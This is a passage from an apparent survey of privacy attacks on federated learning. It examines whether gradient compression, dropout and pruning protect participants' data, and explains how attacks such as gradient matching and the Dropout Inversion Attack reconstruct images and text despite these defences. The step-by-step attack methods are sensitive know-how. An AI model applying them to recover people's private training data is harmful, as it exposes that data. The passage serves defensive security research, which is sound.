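Reducing the dimension of the gradient can also harm the model's training. *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves with a counterexample that PowerSGD does not always converge. In that example, the training loss stopped falling with both optimisers tried.

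### Tests that found some protection

*Enhancing the Privacy of Federated Learning with Sketching* (2019) proposed random projections, also called sketches, partly for their expected privacy benefits, but it only conjectured bounds on leakage and left proving them to future work.

*Intrinisic Gradient Compression for Federated Learning* (Melas-Kyriazi and Wang, 2021) reports a small experiment that projected gradients onto a fixed random subspace. Some models still trained well. BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, classified the sentiment of film reviews with 89.5 percent accuracy when each gradient was reduced to 25,600 numbers, and 82.8 percent when it was reduced to 200. Training GPT-2 to continue conversations was harder. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 13.9 without compression to 14.8 with about 4.2 million numbers and 20.6 with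 65,536.

Melas-Kyriazi and Wang tested the privacy of their compression method on one photograph of a dog, using an image classifier with 60 million parameters. They ran the gradient matching attack of Zhu and colleagues, which adjusts an artificial image until its gradient resembles the observed one. The attack reconstructed the photograph fairly well from the full gradient. When they compressed the gradient to 65,536 numbers, the result looked much less like the photograph, though the dog's outline was still visible. They concluded that their method reduces the problem, but that solving it would take something like differential privacy.

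One photograph is little evidence, and they describe no change to the attack to account for the compression. That omission matters because the restored gradient RᵀRg equals the true gradient only on average. In *Sketching for First Order Method*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2022) show that its expected squared length is at most 1 + 2D/s or 1 + 3D/s times that of the true gradient, depending on the type of matrix. Reducing D = 60 million numbers to s = 65,536 makes D/s about 900, so the restored gradient may consist almost entirely of noise. If the attacker compares this noisy vector with the complete gradient of each candidate, even the true photograph is a bad match.

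The attacker can project the candidate's gradient with the same matrix R before comparing. The true photograph then matches exactly, because both gradients are distorted in the same way. Song and colleagues analysed an attacker who sees the projected gradient, the matrix and the model, and concluded that the attack is "no harder than that without any sketching". Their argument is theoretical and depends on mathematical conditions on the model, but it led them to add random noise to their own training method for differential privacy.

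Strong compression may still destroy detail that no attack can restore. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, a colour photograph has 150,528 values, more than twice the 65,536 numbers in the compressed gradient. Because neighbouring pixels are similar, an attacker with a good model of photographs needs fewer numbers than the image has values, but must still guess any detail the gradient does not determine. A 32 by 32 image has 3,072 values, so a compressed gradient of the same size would contain about 21 numbers for each value.

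### Hiding the model from other participants

The best experimental evidence for projection comes from a scheme that compresses the model's weights as well as the participants' data. In *Matrix Sketching for Secure Collaborative Machine Learning* (Zhang and Wang, 2019), the server draws a new random matrix S in every round and sends the participants WS instead of a layer's weights W. In the paper's MNIST experiments, WS has half as many columns as W. The participants compress the layer's input with the same S and compute their gradients on this smaller layer.

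A fellow participant can no longer get the others' update by subtracting successive versions of the joint model, because each version has gone through a different projection. The attacker can try to undo the projections first and estimate the change as

W_old S_old S_oldᵀ − W_new S_new S_newᵀ.

This estimate is again correct on average, but its error grows with the size of the weights. The weights are usually much larger than the change between rounds, so the noise is larger than the update.

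Zhang and Wang tried the 2018 property attack on a gender classifier for face photographs, with two participants and a server. The attacker aimed to infer whether a batch included photographs of Africans. Projection reduced the attack's AUC from 1.0 to 0.5 when the attacker was a fellow participant, and to 0.726 when it was the server. Gradient matching produced images like random noise for both attackers.

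They adapted the fellow participant's attack to the defence, testing the estimate above and a second that uses the pseudo-inverse of S. Both were far from the true update. But their proof covers only the first, and they acknowledge that they could not prove a bound for every possible estimate. Both estimates use just two consecutive rounds. Since the weights change slowly, an attacker might do better by combining many rounds.

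The server is a more serious problem because it knows both W and S, so it can feed its own candidate images through the same compressed network. An AUC of 0.726 for one batch is also less reassuring if the property holds for the victim's whole dataset. If scores follow a bell curve and rounds are independent, as assumed earlier, averaging the scores over nine rounds raises the AUC to about 0.96.

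The scheme had little effect on final accuracy, but it slowed training. A fully connected network needed between 2.6 and 3.7 times as many rounds to reach 97 percent accuracy on MNIST, so the server receives more updates to analyse. Zhang and Wang recommend adding cryptographic protection against the server.

### Attackers who compress the gradient themselves

Some attackers reduce the gradient's dimension for their own convenience and still succeed. Melis and colleagues used max pooling, which kept only the largest value in each block of the gradient, and reached AUC scores between 0.91 and 1.0 for all 16 combinations of task and property they tried on a collection of face photographs. These scores are weak evidence about defences, because the attacker could choose a summary that kept the property visible, and a server could hardly train a model on the block maxima alone.

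Feature hashing is closer to what a defender would do. Wu and colleagues trained a neural network on auxiliary data to turn gradients back into images or text. For BERT, with 86 million trainable parameters, its first layer would have needed about 52 billion weights, so they first hashed the gradients into fewer bins. The table compares their results for single examples with the best earlier attack they tested, which did not hash the gradient. The last two columns give the mean squared error for images, where lower is better, and the share of correct tokens (words or parts of words) for text.

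| Model under attack | Parameters trained | Size after hashing | Hashed gradient | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, images | 270,000 | 50% | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| Small transformer, text | 1.1 million | 10% | 90% | 74% |
| BERT, text | 86 million | 1% | 62% | 8% |

The better scores do not mean that hashing helps the attack, since the methods differ in other ways and Wu and colleagues also used auxiliary data. The bins were chosen at random, independently of the victim's data, so if the victim had hashed his gradient into the same bins before sending it, the attacker's network would have received the same numbers and made the same reconstructions. Hashing to 50, 10 or 1 percent would therefore not have stopped this attack on these models.

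The attacker needs to know the victim's bins, because a network trained on different ones would fail. But the server needs them too, to restore the compressed gradient, so keeping them secret can help only against outsiders, or against other participants if the scheme doesn't give everyone the same seed.

These results also do not cover the strongest compression. One percent of BERT's gradient is 860,000 numbers, while Melas-Kyriazi and Wang trained the same kind of model with 200. An attacker could not rebuild a detailed photograph from 200 numbers without guessing most of it, but a sentence contains much less information. Sixteen tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take about 250 bits, and 200 numbers of 32 bits each can hold 6,400. The size of the compressed gradient alone therefore does not rule out recovering the sentence, but whether an attack could do so is an open question.

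## Dropout

Dropout is a standard remedy for overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Because different neurons are off in each training step, the network cannot come to depend on any one of them. If z is the list of a layer's outputs, the next layer receives

z′ = (ψ ∘ z) / (1 − p),

where p is the dropout rate, the probability that a given neuron is off, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list ψ is the dropout mask, with a 0 for every neuron that is off and a 1 for every other neuron. Dividing by 1 − p makes up for the missing outputs, so z′ equals z on average. Each example gets a new mask in each step, and the finished model runs without dropout.

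Many models already use dropout, so using it as a defence would add no overhead. The weights into and out of a dropped neuron get a gradient of zero, so the attacker sees fewer informative entries. The mask recording which neurons were dropped also never leaves the victim's machine, so the attacker cannot tell exactly which network produced the gradient.

The argument about zeros is weak for batches because each example has its own mask. Dropout removes many examples' contributions from a neuron's row of the gradient, but the row is zero only if the neuron was off for every example. With a dropout rate of 0.5 and batches of 12, the size Melis and colleagues used for the CSI reviews, this happens to one neuron in 4,096. Even at a rate of 0.9, it happens to only 28 percent of neurons.

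### Better property inference

Melis and colleagues added dropout after the max-pooling layers of their review classifier and used the batch property classifier to infer whether the authors came from Antwerp. These are the AUC scores of the attack and of the joint model on its own task:

| Dropout rate | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
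| Joint model | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

More dropout made the attack stronger. The attacker's AUC for distinguishing batches of Antwerp reviews from batches of other reviews rose from 0.94 at a dropout rate of 0.1 to 0.99 at 0.7. Without dropout, the AUC was 0.93 in the test of selective sharing, so even the lowest rate gave no protection. The model's performance did not fall at rates up to 0.5 and fell slightly at higher rates.

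The unknown mask does not hinder this attack, because the attacker never tries to reproduce the victim's gradient. He can leave dropout on when he computes the gradients for training his classifier, so that it learns which signs of the property persist across masks.

That explains why dropout might fail as a defence, but not why it helped the attacker. Melis and colleagues suggest that randomly removing features forces the model to learn more informative ones, as in feature bagging, a method that trains many classifiers on random subsets of the features. They add that dropout increases the variance between participants' updates, but they tested neither idea experimentally.

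The point about features is plausible. Because dropout can remove any of a neuron's neighbours, each neuron has to carry more usable information itself, and some of that information may concern where the author lives. The point about variance is harder to follow, since random variation usually makes two groups harder to tell apart. A simpler possibility is that dropout slows the model's fit to its training examples. Errors and gradients shrink as a model fits, so with dropout the updates may carry a strong signal for longer.

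Training a model with dropout and then attacking gradients computed without it would help narrow down the cause. If the attack still improved, the cause would lie in the trained model and not in the masks. The result comes from one property of one small corpus, with two participants, so it may not hold for other models. It still shows that dropout cannot be relied on to weaken property inference.

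### Unmixing a batch

Dropout can also help an attacker recover training images exactly. If a neuron in a fully connected first layer responds to only one image in the batch, its row of the weight gradient is a scaled copy of that image, and dividing the row by the neuron's bias gradient gives the image. Enthoven and Al-Ars (2021), in *Fidel*, built an attack that uses such rows and found that dropout after the first fully connected layer makes them more common.

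A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the layer has 128 neurons, the batch has 10 images, and each neuron responds to any given image with probability one half, independently of the rest. A neuron then responds to exactly one image with probability 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 percent, so the layer has only one or two clean rows. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 lowers the chance of a response to one quarter. The probability of a clean row rises to 10 × 0.25 × 0.75⁹, or about 19 percent, giving about 24 clean rows. The average number of exposed images rises from about one to about nine of the ten.

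Enthoven and Al-Ars tested the attack on MNIST with a fully connected network whose first layer had 128 neurons. They counted an image as fully revealed if its correlation with the original was at least 0.98, and averaged their results over 200 runs. In the worst case for the victim, the attack revealed about 20 of 30 images. Both dropout and the ReLU activation function increased the number of images revealed.

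The calculation above would predict almost no clean rows with 30 images. Real neurons evidently respond more selectively than the coin tosses it assumes, and a row does not have to be perfectly clean to reveal an image. An image that contributes ten times as much to a row as any other is still easy to recognise.

Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2022), in *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage*, reply that a victim can easily stop such analytical attacks by removing the model's biases, which leaves the attacker nothing to divide by. This seems too optimistic for images. Without the bias entry, a clean row is still a multiple of the image, so the attacker gets the picture at an unknown brightness, or as a negative. Enthoven and Al-Ars also make this point, and their correlation score is unaffected by such differences.

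Their attack is more limited by the network's design. If convolutional layers come first, the clean rows contain only features, so Enthoven and Al-Ars had to train a second network on auxiliary data to turn these features back into images. This revealed about 13 of 20 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

### Early reports that dropout blocks reconstruction

Dropout did appear to hinder gradient matching, because that attack requires the attacker to simulate the victim's computation. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, noticed that a model with dropout returns a different gradient at every query. The attacker's gradient therefore became "elusive and unable to converge" to the victim's. They mention this in a short passage, without figures, as an example of a wider rule that anything making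 gradients less complete or less unique can hamper the attack.

The victim draws the dropout masks once and sends the resulting gradient, so that gradient stays fixed during the attack. Only the attacker's simulation changes from one step to the next, and the attacker could prevent this by switching dropout off or using the same masks at every step.

Zheng (2021) proposed dropout as a defence in *Dropout against Deep Leakage from Gradients*. He put a dropout layer before the final classifier of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and attacked the network on CIFAR-10. After 5,800 iterations, the root mean squared error of the reconstructions was 0.533 without dropout, 0.598 at a dropout rate of 0.3, 0.584 at 0.4 and 0.612 at 0.5. He recommended rates between 0.3 and 0.5.

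The increase in error is small and uneven, and the error without dropout is oddly high. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain mid-grey image has an error of at most 0.5, and the attack did worse than that before Zheng added any dropout. By comparison, Zhu and colleagues' mean squared errors below 0.03 correspond to root mean squared errors below about 0.17. Because the attack works so poorly on the undefended model, its results are weak evidence about the defence.

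Zheng found that some image content remained recoverable even at high dropout rates, and that an attacker could still extract the label. He recommended cryptography for very sensitive data.

### The attacker's network and the victim's

Scheliga and colleagues first confirmed that dropout stops the usual attack. They used the method of Geiping and colleagues, which compares the directions of two gradients and favours smooth images. Their targets included a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, a dropout rate of 0.25 reduced the SSIM of the reconstructions from 0.87 to 0.01. The model's accuracy rose from 64.5 to 70.8 percent, so dropout seemed to improve both privacy and performance.

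They traced the failure to a mismatch between the victim's network and the attacker's. The victim computes his gradient on a network with certain neurons missing. If the attacker draws new masks in every iteration, he tries to match that gradient with a different network each time. If he switches dropout off, his network stays the same but includes neurons that the victim's lacked. In both cases, even the true image would fail to produce the observed gradient.

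A layer with two neurons shows how misleading this can be. Let the input be (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), and suppose that the errors are 0.5 and −1.0 when both neurons are on. The victim switches off the second neuron, and the error at the first becomes, say, 0.8. He sends these entries:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

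An attacker who guesses the input correctly but leaves both neurons on gets a gradient with eight non-zero entries. Its cosine similarity with the victim's gradient is only 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the attacker has no reason to think the guess is right. The victim's gradient still contains all the information about the input, since dividing its first row by 0.80 recovers the input exactly. Gradient matching fails only because the attacker simulates the wrong network.

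Scheliga and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the attacker the victim's masks. For the transformer at a rate of 0.25, this raised the SSIM from 0.01 to 0.93, higher than without dropout. They attribute the improvement to the zeros in the gradient, which match automatically when the mask is right and leave the attacker fewer values to fit. Known masks also helped against the fully connected network, though the SSIM declined to 0.78 at a rate of 0.75. That decline probably reflects a difficult search rather than lost information, since one active neuron in the first layer is enough to reveal a single image by division.

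### Estimating the mask

A real attacker does not have the masks, but he can treat them as further unknowns. The Dropout Inversion Attack, which Scheliga and colleagues designed for this purpose, looks for an image x′ and a set of masks Ψ that together minimise

D( g, ∇L(F_Ψ(x′), y) ) + λΩ.

Here g is the victim's gradient, F_Ψ is the network with the masks Ψ, y is the label and D is the distance between the two gradients. The last term, λΩ, penalises implausible solutions. The attack proceeds as follows:

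1. Start with a random image and random masks.
2. Compute the gradient that this image produces with these masks.
3. Measure its distance from the victim's gradient.
4. Change every pixel and every mask entry slightly in the direction that reduces the distance.
5. Repeat until the distance stops falling.

The victim's mask entries are all 0 or 1, while the attacker's can take any value in between. Rounding the attacker's entries made the search unstable. In the experiments, the attacker knew the labels, which he can usually calculate from the last layer's gradient.

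The table shows results for single images from CIFAR-10. Accuracy is measured on the jointly trained model, and the last three columns give the SSIM of the reconstructions.

| Network | Dropout rate | Accuracy | Usual attack | Masks known | Masks estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 54.7% | 1.00 | – | – |
| Fully connected | 0.25 | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Fully connected | 0.5 | 38.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
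| Small transformer | 0 | 64.5% | 0.87 | – | – |
| Small transformer | 0.25 | 70.8% | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Small transformer | 0.5 | 67.0% | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Estimating the masks made the transformer reconstructions almost as good as they were without dropout. For the fully connected network at a dropout rate of 0.5, estimating the masks even gave better reconstructions than using the true ones.

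The attack can succeed because dropout masks add few unknowns compared with the size of the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the fully connected network's three masks add 1,536, so the attacker has 4,608 unknowns to solve for and about 2.1 million gradient entries to work with. Each mask entry affects hundreds of gradient entries. Random noise of the kind used for differential privacy instead adds a separate unknown to every gradient entry, so the attacker cannot solve for it.

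When the gradient comes from a single example, an attacker can read some masks without a search, because a dropped neuron leaves a row of zeros in the gradient of a fully connected layer. This doesn't work with activation functions such as ReLU, which also produce rows of zeros. Scheliga and colleagues started the search from masks obtained this way and found no consistent advantage over starting from random masks.

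#### How accurate the masks need to be

Scheliga and colleagues found that reconstructions tended to be better when the attacker's masks were closer to the victim's. But for the transformer, the masks were not very close even when the reconstructed image was good. At a dropout rate of 0.25, their average squared distance from the true masks was 0.35. Two unrelated random masks would be 0.375 apart on average, if the distance is averaged over mask entries, as the size of the figures suggests.

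So the attack may not need to recover the victim's exact dropout masks. Adjusting its own mask values may compensate for enough of the mismatch to let it reconstruct the image. This would also explain how estimated masks could beat the true ones on the fully connected network, since adjustable masks give the search more ways to avoid getting stuck. If so, masks that are hard to guess exactly give the victim little protection.

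The attacker does know one fact about the masks, because the dropout rate is part of the model's design. Scheliga and colleagues used it in a penalty,

Ω(Ψ) = Σᵢ | p − (1 − mean(ψᵢ)) |,

which grows when the share of neurons that mask i switches off differs from p. It made little difference for the fully connected network, whose SSIM was already close to 1 at a rate of 0.25. For the transformer it clearly improved the reconstructions, especially with more than one image in the batch. If the attacker doesn't know the rate, he can still run the attack without this penalty.

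#### Larger models and convolutional networks

They then attacked ViT-B/16, a full-sized vision transformer, on photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They used a dropout rate of 0.1, as the model's designers recommend. The usual attack's reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.56 without dropout and 0.01 with it, and the new attack's reached 0.72.

Convolutional networks were easier to attack. With one dropout layer before the final classifier, as Zheng proposed, the new attack reached an SSIM of about 0.88 for LeNet on CIFAR-10 at every dropout rate up to 0.75, while the usual attack's score fell to 0.21. On ResNet-18, a deeper network, the new attack scored about 0.7 at each rate, compared with 0.64 for the usual attack without dropout. Scheliga and colleagues argue that a single dropout layer leaves enough information in the gradients of the other layers. Raising the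 dropout rate does not help, which undermines the case for Zheng's defence.

### Where the attack struggles

Each image in a batch has its own masks, so larger batches add many unknowns. A transformer has far more unknowns than a fully connected network because it applies dropout separately to every patch. On CIFAR-10, an attacker targeting the transformer has to estimate 489,792 values for one image and about 7.8 million for 16, compared with only 73,728 for 16 images with the fully connected network. The table shows how the SSIM changes with batch size, before the attacker adds the penalty on the dropout rate.

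| Network and data | Dropout rate | 1 image | 4 images | 8 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Small transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Small transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Small transformer, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

Scheliga and colleagues regard an SSIM below 0.6 as critical and say that the SSIM for transformers falls below this at dropout rates of at least 0.5 with batches of at least 4 images. This is true of CIFAR-10, where the SSIM with 8 images was already below 0.6 at a rate of 0.25. On MNIST, however, it was still 0.74 with 8 images at a rate of 0.5.

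They advise against such high rates for transformers because they reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the transformer was 67.0 percent accurate at a rate of 0.5, compared with 70.8 percent at the best rate, 0.25, and 64.5 percent without dropout. A participant might well accept the accuracy at 0.5 if dropout prevented reconstruction. At a rate of 0.75, accuracy fell to 45.1 percent.

Larger batches make gradient matching harder even without dropout, and all the runs with larger batches used dropout, so the table does not prove that dropout causes the decline. The steeper fall at the higher dropout rate suggests that dropout contributes, but measuring its effect would require running the same batches without it. The penalty on the dropout rate also improved the attack on larger batches, so these scores are not the best the attack can achieve.

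Even for single images, the results for transformers depend on the set-up. In a preliminary comparison of ways to initialise the masks, the small transformer's SSIM at a dropout rate of 0.25 was between 0.49 and 0.57, compared with 0.86 in the main experiment.

More importantly, the attack covers only a single local training step. Under federated averaging, a participant takes many local steps, each with new masks. Scheliga and colleagues expect this to make the attack much more complex, and they did not attempt it in that setting. Their results therefore apply most directly to FedSGD with small batches.

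### Dropout in language models

Language models commonly use dropout during training, but Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, found that the code for three earlier attacks turned it off. The risk to models trained with dropout may therefore be lower than those attacks suggested.

Feng and colleagues adapted mask estimation to BERT and similar models. Their attack, GRAB, first adjusts artificial word representations and dropout masks together to identify the tokens in the text. It then searches for the token order that best reproduces the gradient, and starts the next round from the result.

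In the settings that earlier attacks had used, GRAB recovered up to 92.9 percent of the training text. With dropout on and the embedding layer fixed, it outperformed the best earlier attack by up to 48.5 percentage points. Feng and colleagues report that it remained effective across various dropout rates and with batches of up to 128. This suggests that the difficulty with batches of images does not necessarily apply to text, where each position can hold only one of a limited number of tokens. However, the comparison with earlier attacks does not isolate the effect of mask estimation, because GRAB also orders the tokens differently.

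Researchers who study image attacks have largely accepted Scheliga and colleagues' result. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) describes dropout as a defence that seemed effective until the Dropout Inversion Attack, and notes that this attack sometimes did better with dropout than other attacks did without it. The paper summarises the earlier work and does not test dropout itself.

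### How much information dropout can remove

Experiments with particular attacks cannot rule out a better one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, instead derived bounds on the reconstruction error for a network with two layers and random weights. Without a defence, one known attack has an error of at most about

B √(d/m),

where B is the batch size, d the number of input values and m the number of hidden neurons. The bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A wider network leaks more, because each neuron gives the attacker another view of the same data.

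Liu and colleagues treat dropout as a reduction in width. At a dropout rate of p, about (1 − p)m of the m neurons remain, so the bound grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − p), which is 1.4 at a rate of 0.5 and 3.2 at 0.9. Doubling the number of neurons would cancel the effect of a rate of 0.5. Their lower bound, which limits how well any attack can do when the gradient also contains random noise, grows by the same factor.

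The argument is based on how many neurons remain and does not account for the difficulty of identifying them. It applies best when the attacker can see or estimate the masks, and it provides little evidence about a transformer with millions of unknown mask entries. In the simple network it covers, switching off half the neurons raises the bound on the attacker's error by only about 40 percent.

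## Pruned gradients and the reconstruction of images and text

Sharing only a tenth of the gradient did little to stop property inference. Reconstructing an image takes far more information, so withholding entries could plausibly do more to prevent reconstruction. Most tests of this idea use gradient pruning, in which the participant sets the smallest entries to zero and sends the rest. Pruning is nearly the same as the "largest values" rule of 2015.

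### Gradient matching

Gradient matching also works on networks that begin with convolutional layers, because the attacker searches for the data instead of calculating them. In the 2019 attack by Zhu and colleagues, he fills an image x′ and a label y′ with random numbers. He feeds these dummy data to the shared model F, computes the dummy gradient, and measures its squared distance from the victim's gradient g:

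D = ‖ ∇L(F(x′), y′) − g ‖².

The attacker then changes the pixels and the label slightly in the direction that reduces D, and repeats. Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the model's parameters to fit the data, the attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the data to fit a gradient. When D is close to zero, the dummy data usually match the victim's.

The search requires second derivatives, because the dummy gradient is already a derivative. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU activations in their image classifier, a ResNet-56, with a smooth function. They also removed the network's strides, the steps by which a convolution skips pixels. All their models had random, untrained parameters. After up to 1,200 iterations, the reconstructed digits, house numbers, objects and faces were nearly identical to the originals, apart from a few wrong pixels.

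Words can't change slightly the way pixels can, so for text the attacker adjusts the list of numbers that represents each word, then picks the vocabulary entry closest to each result. Zhu and colleagues tried this on BERT with three passages from a conference website and recovered most of the wording after 30 iterations.

Batches are harder to reconstruct because any order of the images gives the same gradient. Eight images have 40,320 possible orders, and the search can move towards several of them at once. Updating one dummy image at a time helped, and the attack worked for batches of up to eight images and resolutions of up to 64 by 64 pixels.

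### The first tests of pruning

Zhu and colleagues also tested several defences, including pruning between 1 and 70 percent of the gradient's entries. Pruning up to 10 percent had almost no effect. At 20 percent the reconstructions had obvious artefacts, and at higher rates they were unrecognisable.

The alternatives to pruning either failed to stop the attack or greatly reduced the model's accuracy. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.01 to the gradients stopped the attack but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 76.3 to 45.3 percent. Rounding the gradient entries to 8 bits also stopped it but lowered accuracy to 53.7 percent. Rounding to 16 bits barely lowered accuracy but gave no protection.

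Zhu and colleagues gave no accuracy for a model trained on pruned gradients. They relied on earlier compression research, which had shrunk gradients more than 300-fold without making the model less accurate. That means pruning over 99 percent of the entries, far more than the roughly 20 percent the attack could tolerate. They concluded that pruning was the most effective defence that leaves the training set-up unchanged.

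The cited compression methods use error compensation. Each participant stores the pruned entries locally and adds them to later gradients until the accumulated values are large enough to send. Much of the withheld information may therefore still reach the server later, mixed with information from other batches.

### A stronger attack and a higher threshold

Two years later, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, using the stronger attack of Geiping and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked 50 of its images, giving the attacker the labels and some batch statistics that a real attacker might lack. They scored the reconstructions with LPIPS, which compares how a trained neural network responds to two images. A lower score means that the reconstruction is more similar to the original,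 and so that more has leaked.

| Entries pruned | Model accuracy | LPIPS, 1 image | LPIPS, batch of 16 | LPIPS, batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 93.2% | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 93.0% | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 90.6% | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 95% | 89.9% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 88.6% | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 99.9% | 83.6% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

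Pruning half of the entries had no effect on the reconstruction of single images, and the images were still recognisable at 90 percent. Huang and colleagues concluded that protecting CIFAR-10 images may require pruning at least 99.9 percent, which cost about ten percentage points of accuracy. For MNIST digits and a small convolutional network, the figure was 99.99 percent. (They give the 2019 threshold as 70 percent, but that was the highest rate Zhu and colleagues tried. The 2019 paper itself puts the threshold at about 20 percent.)

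Scores vary widely between images. With 90 percent pruned and one image per batch, the average was 0.35, but the best reconstruction scored 0.14, better than the average without any pruning. The average therefore doesn't show that a participant's most sensitive photograph is protected.

Pruning also did not slow the attack, which Huang and colleagues estimated would take 15 minutes per batch on one graphics card with or without it. Combining 90 percent pruning with InstaHide, a method that trains on mixtures of several private images with randomly flipped signs, protected the images better. Images reconstructed from batches of 32 were almost unrecognisable, but accuracy fell by about seven points.

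### Why the zeros mislead an attacker

The attacks of 2019 and 2021 both compared a complete dummy gradient with a pruned one. A small example shows why this goes wrong. Take again the fully connected layer with input (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and errors 0.5 and −1.0, and suppose the victim prunes half of the eight entries:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 |
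| Neuron 2 | 0 | −0.90 | 0 | −1.00 |

The true input's gradient has four more non-zero entries than this one, so the squared distance between them is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.25. With the same errors, the input (0, 0.9, 0) has a distance of zero. A perfect search would therefore return that input instead of the true one.

The attacker can avoid this, because a gradient full of exact zeros shows that the victim has pruned it. The attacker could compare only the nonzero entries, which fixes the second input value at 0.9 but lets the other two be anything. A better method is to prune the dummy gradient in the same way before comparing. The true input then matches perfectly, and neither of the other two values can exceed 0.45, because the four largest entries of the dummy gradient must be in the same places as the victim's.

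Many other inputs, such as (0.1, 0.9, 0.3), also fit the pruned gradient. In a real network the errors depend on the whole input, which narrows the choice further, but with heavy pruning the attacker will usually need some knowledge of what images look like to choose among the candidates. Pruning makes an attack designed for complete gradients go wrong, which the attacker can correct, but it also removes information that he can't restore.

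A test with an unmodified attack does not separate these effects. *SVDefense* (2025) attacked gradients with 90 percent of the entries pruned, and got better reconstructions when the attack also pruned its dummy gradient. Dropout also seemed to protect a transformer almost completely until the attacker began to estimate the masks. Researchers now try to test defences with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. An adaptive attack can still be poorly designed, so its failure does not prove that the defence works.

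### Searching among smaller images

An attacker can also cope with missing information by searching for fewer unknowns. In *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) attacked colour photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, which have 49,152 values each. Their attacker searches for a version a quarter as wide and a quarter as high, which has 3,072 values. In each iteration, the attacker enlarges this small image to full size, computes the dummy gradient and adjusts the small image to reduce the distance between the dummy gradient and the shared one. Finally, a neural network sharpens the enlarged result. The researchers had trained this network to restore ImageNet photographs that they had blurred, shrunk and made noisy.

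The victims' photographs came from a separate part of ImageNet. Each participant held a batch of 16, trained for five local epochs and sent the change in the model, as in federated averaging. Yue and colleagues tried four kinds of compression:

- pruning 95 percent of the entries
- rounding every entry to 3 bits, which allow at most eight different values
- rounding to 3 bits with a random choice between the two nearest levels
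- sending only the sign of each entry.

The reconstructions showed the main objects and much of the background in every case. For the gradient signs, the attacker had to replace the sign function in the comparison with a smooth function of similar shape, because the sign function jumps from −1 to 1 and gives the search no direction. The resulting images had weak contrast and an average SSIM of 0.37, although a viewer could easily see what they showed. Yue and colleagues concluded that privacy "should not be treated as a byproduct of gradient compression".

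The attack needed both of its parts. Reconstructions were blurry and distorted when it searched for the smaller image without sharpening, and unrecognisable even after 20,000 iterations when it used sharpening but searched over all 49,152 values. Together, the two parts took about 100 iterations and improved LPIPS from 0.7 to 0.2 on complete gradients. Yue and colleagues describe no change to the comparison for pruned gradients. Limiting the search to smooth images seems to have been enough to keep the zeros from throwing it off.

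The set-up is only somewhat more realistic than a single gradient from a single image. The formula treats a local epoch as one step on all the participant's images, so five epochs are apparently five steps, whereas the participant in the earlier example of federated averaging took 240. Reconstruction quality also varied within a batch, and in a test with 128 images the worst reconstructions were almost unrecognisable.

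#### Sharp details from a generator

The sharpening network was trained on ImageNet, so it can add typical grass and fur textures to a blurry picture whether or not the victim's photograph had them. This makes it unclear how much the attacker has learned about the photograph.

In a second version, Yue and colleagues replaced the sharpening with BigGAN, a model that generates realistic pictures of a given class. The attacker searches for the generated picture that best resembles the blurry reconstruction. In one case, the search began with a Bernese mountain dog running on grass in daylight and ended with one standing on dark grass and facing the camera, as in the victim's photograph. The result looked better than the first version's but was less accurate. Its SSIM fell from 0.90 to 0.61, while the overlap between the labels an image classifier gave to the result and to the original rose from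 0.40 to 0.63.

So the gradient revealed the dog's pose and surroundings, and its breed through the class label, while the generator supplied the individual hairs. Filling in such detail hardly matters for a photograph of a dog, but it does for one of a person, and with faces the second version failed to show who the person was.

### Training a network to invert the gradient

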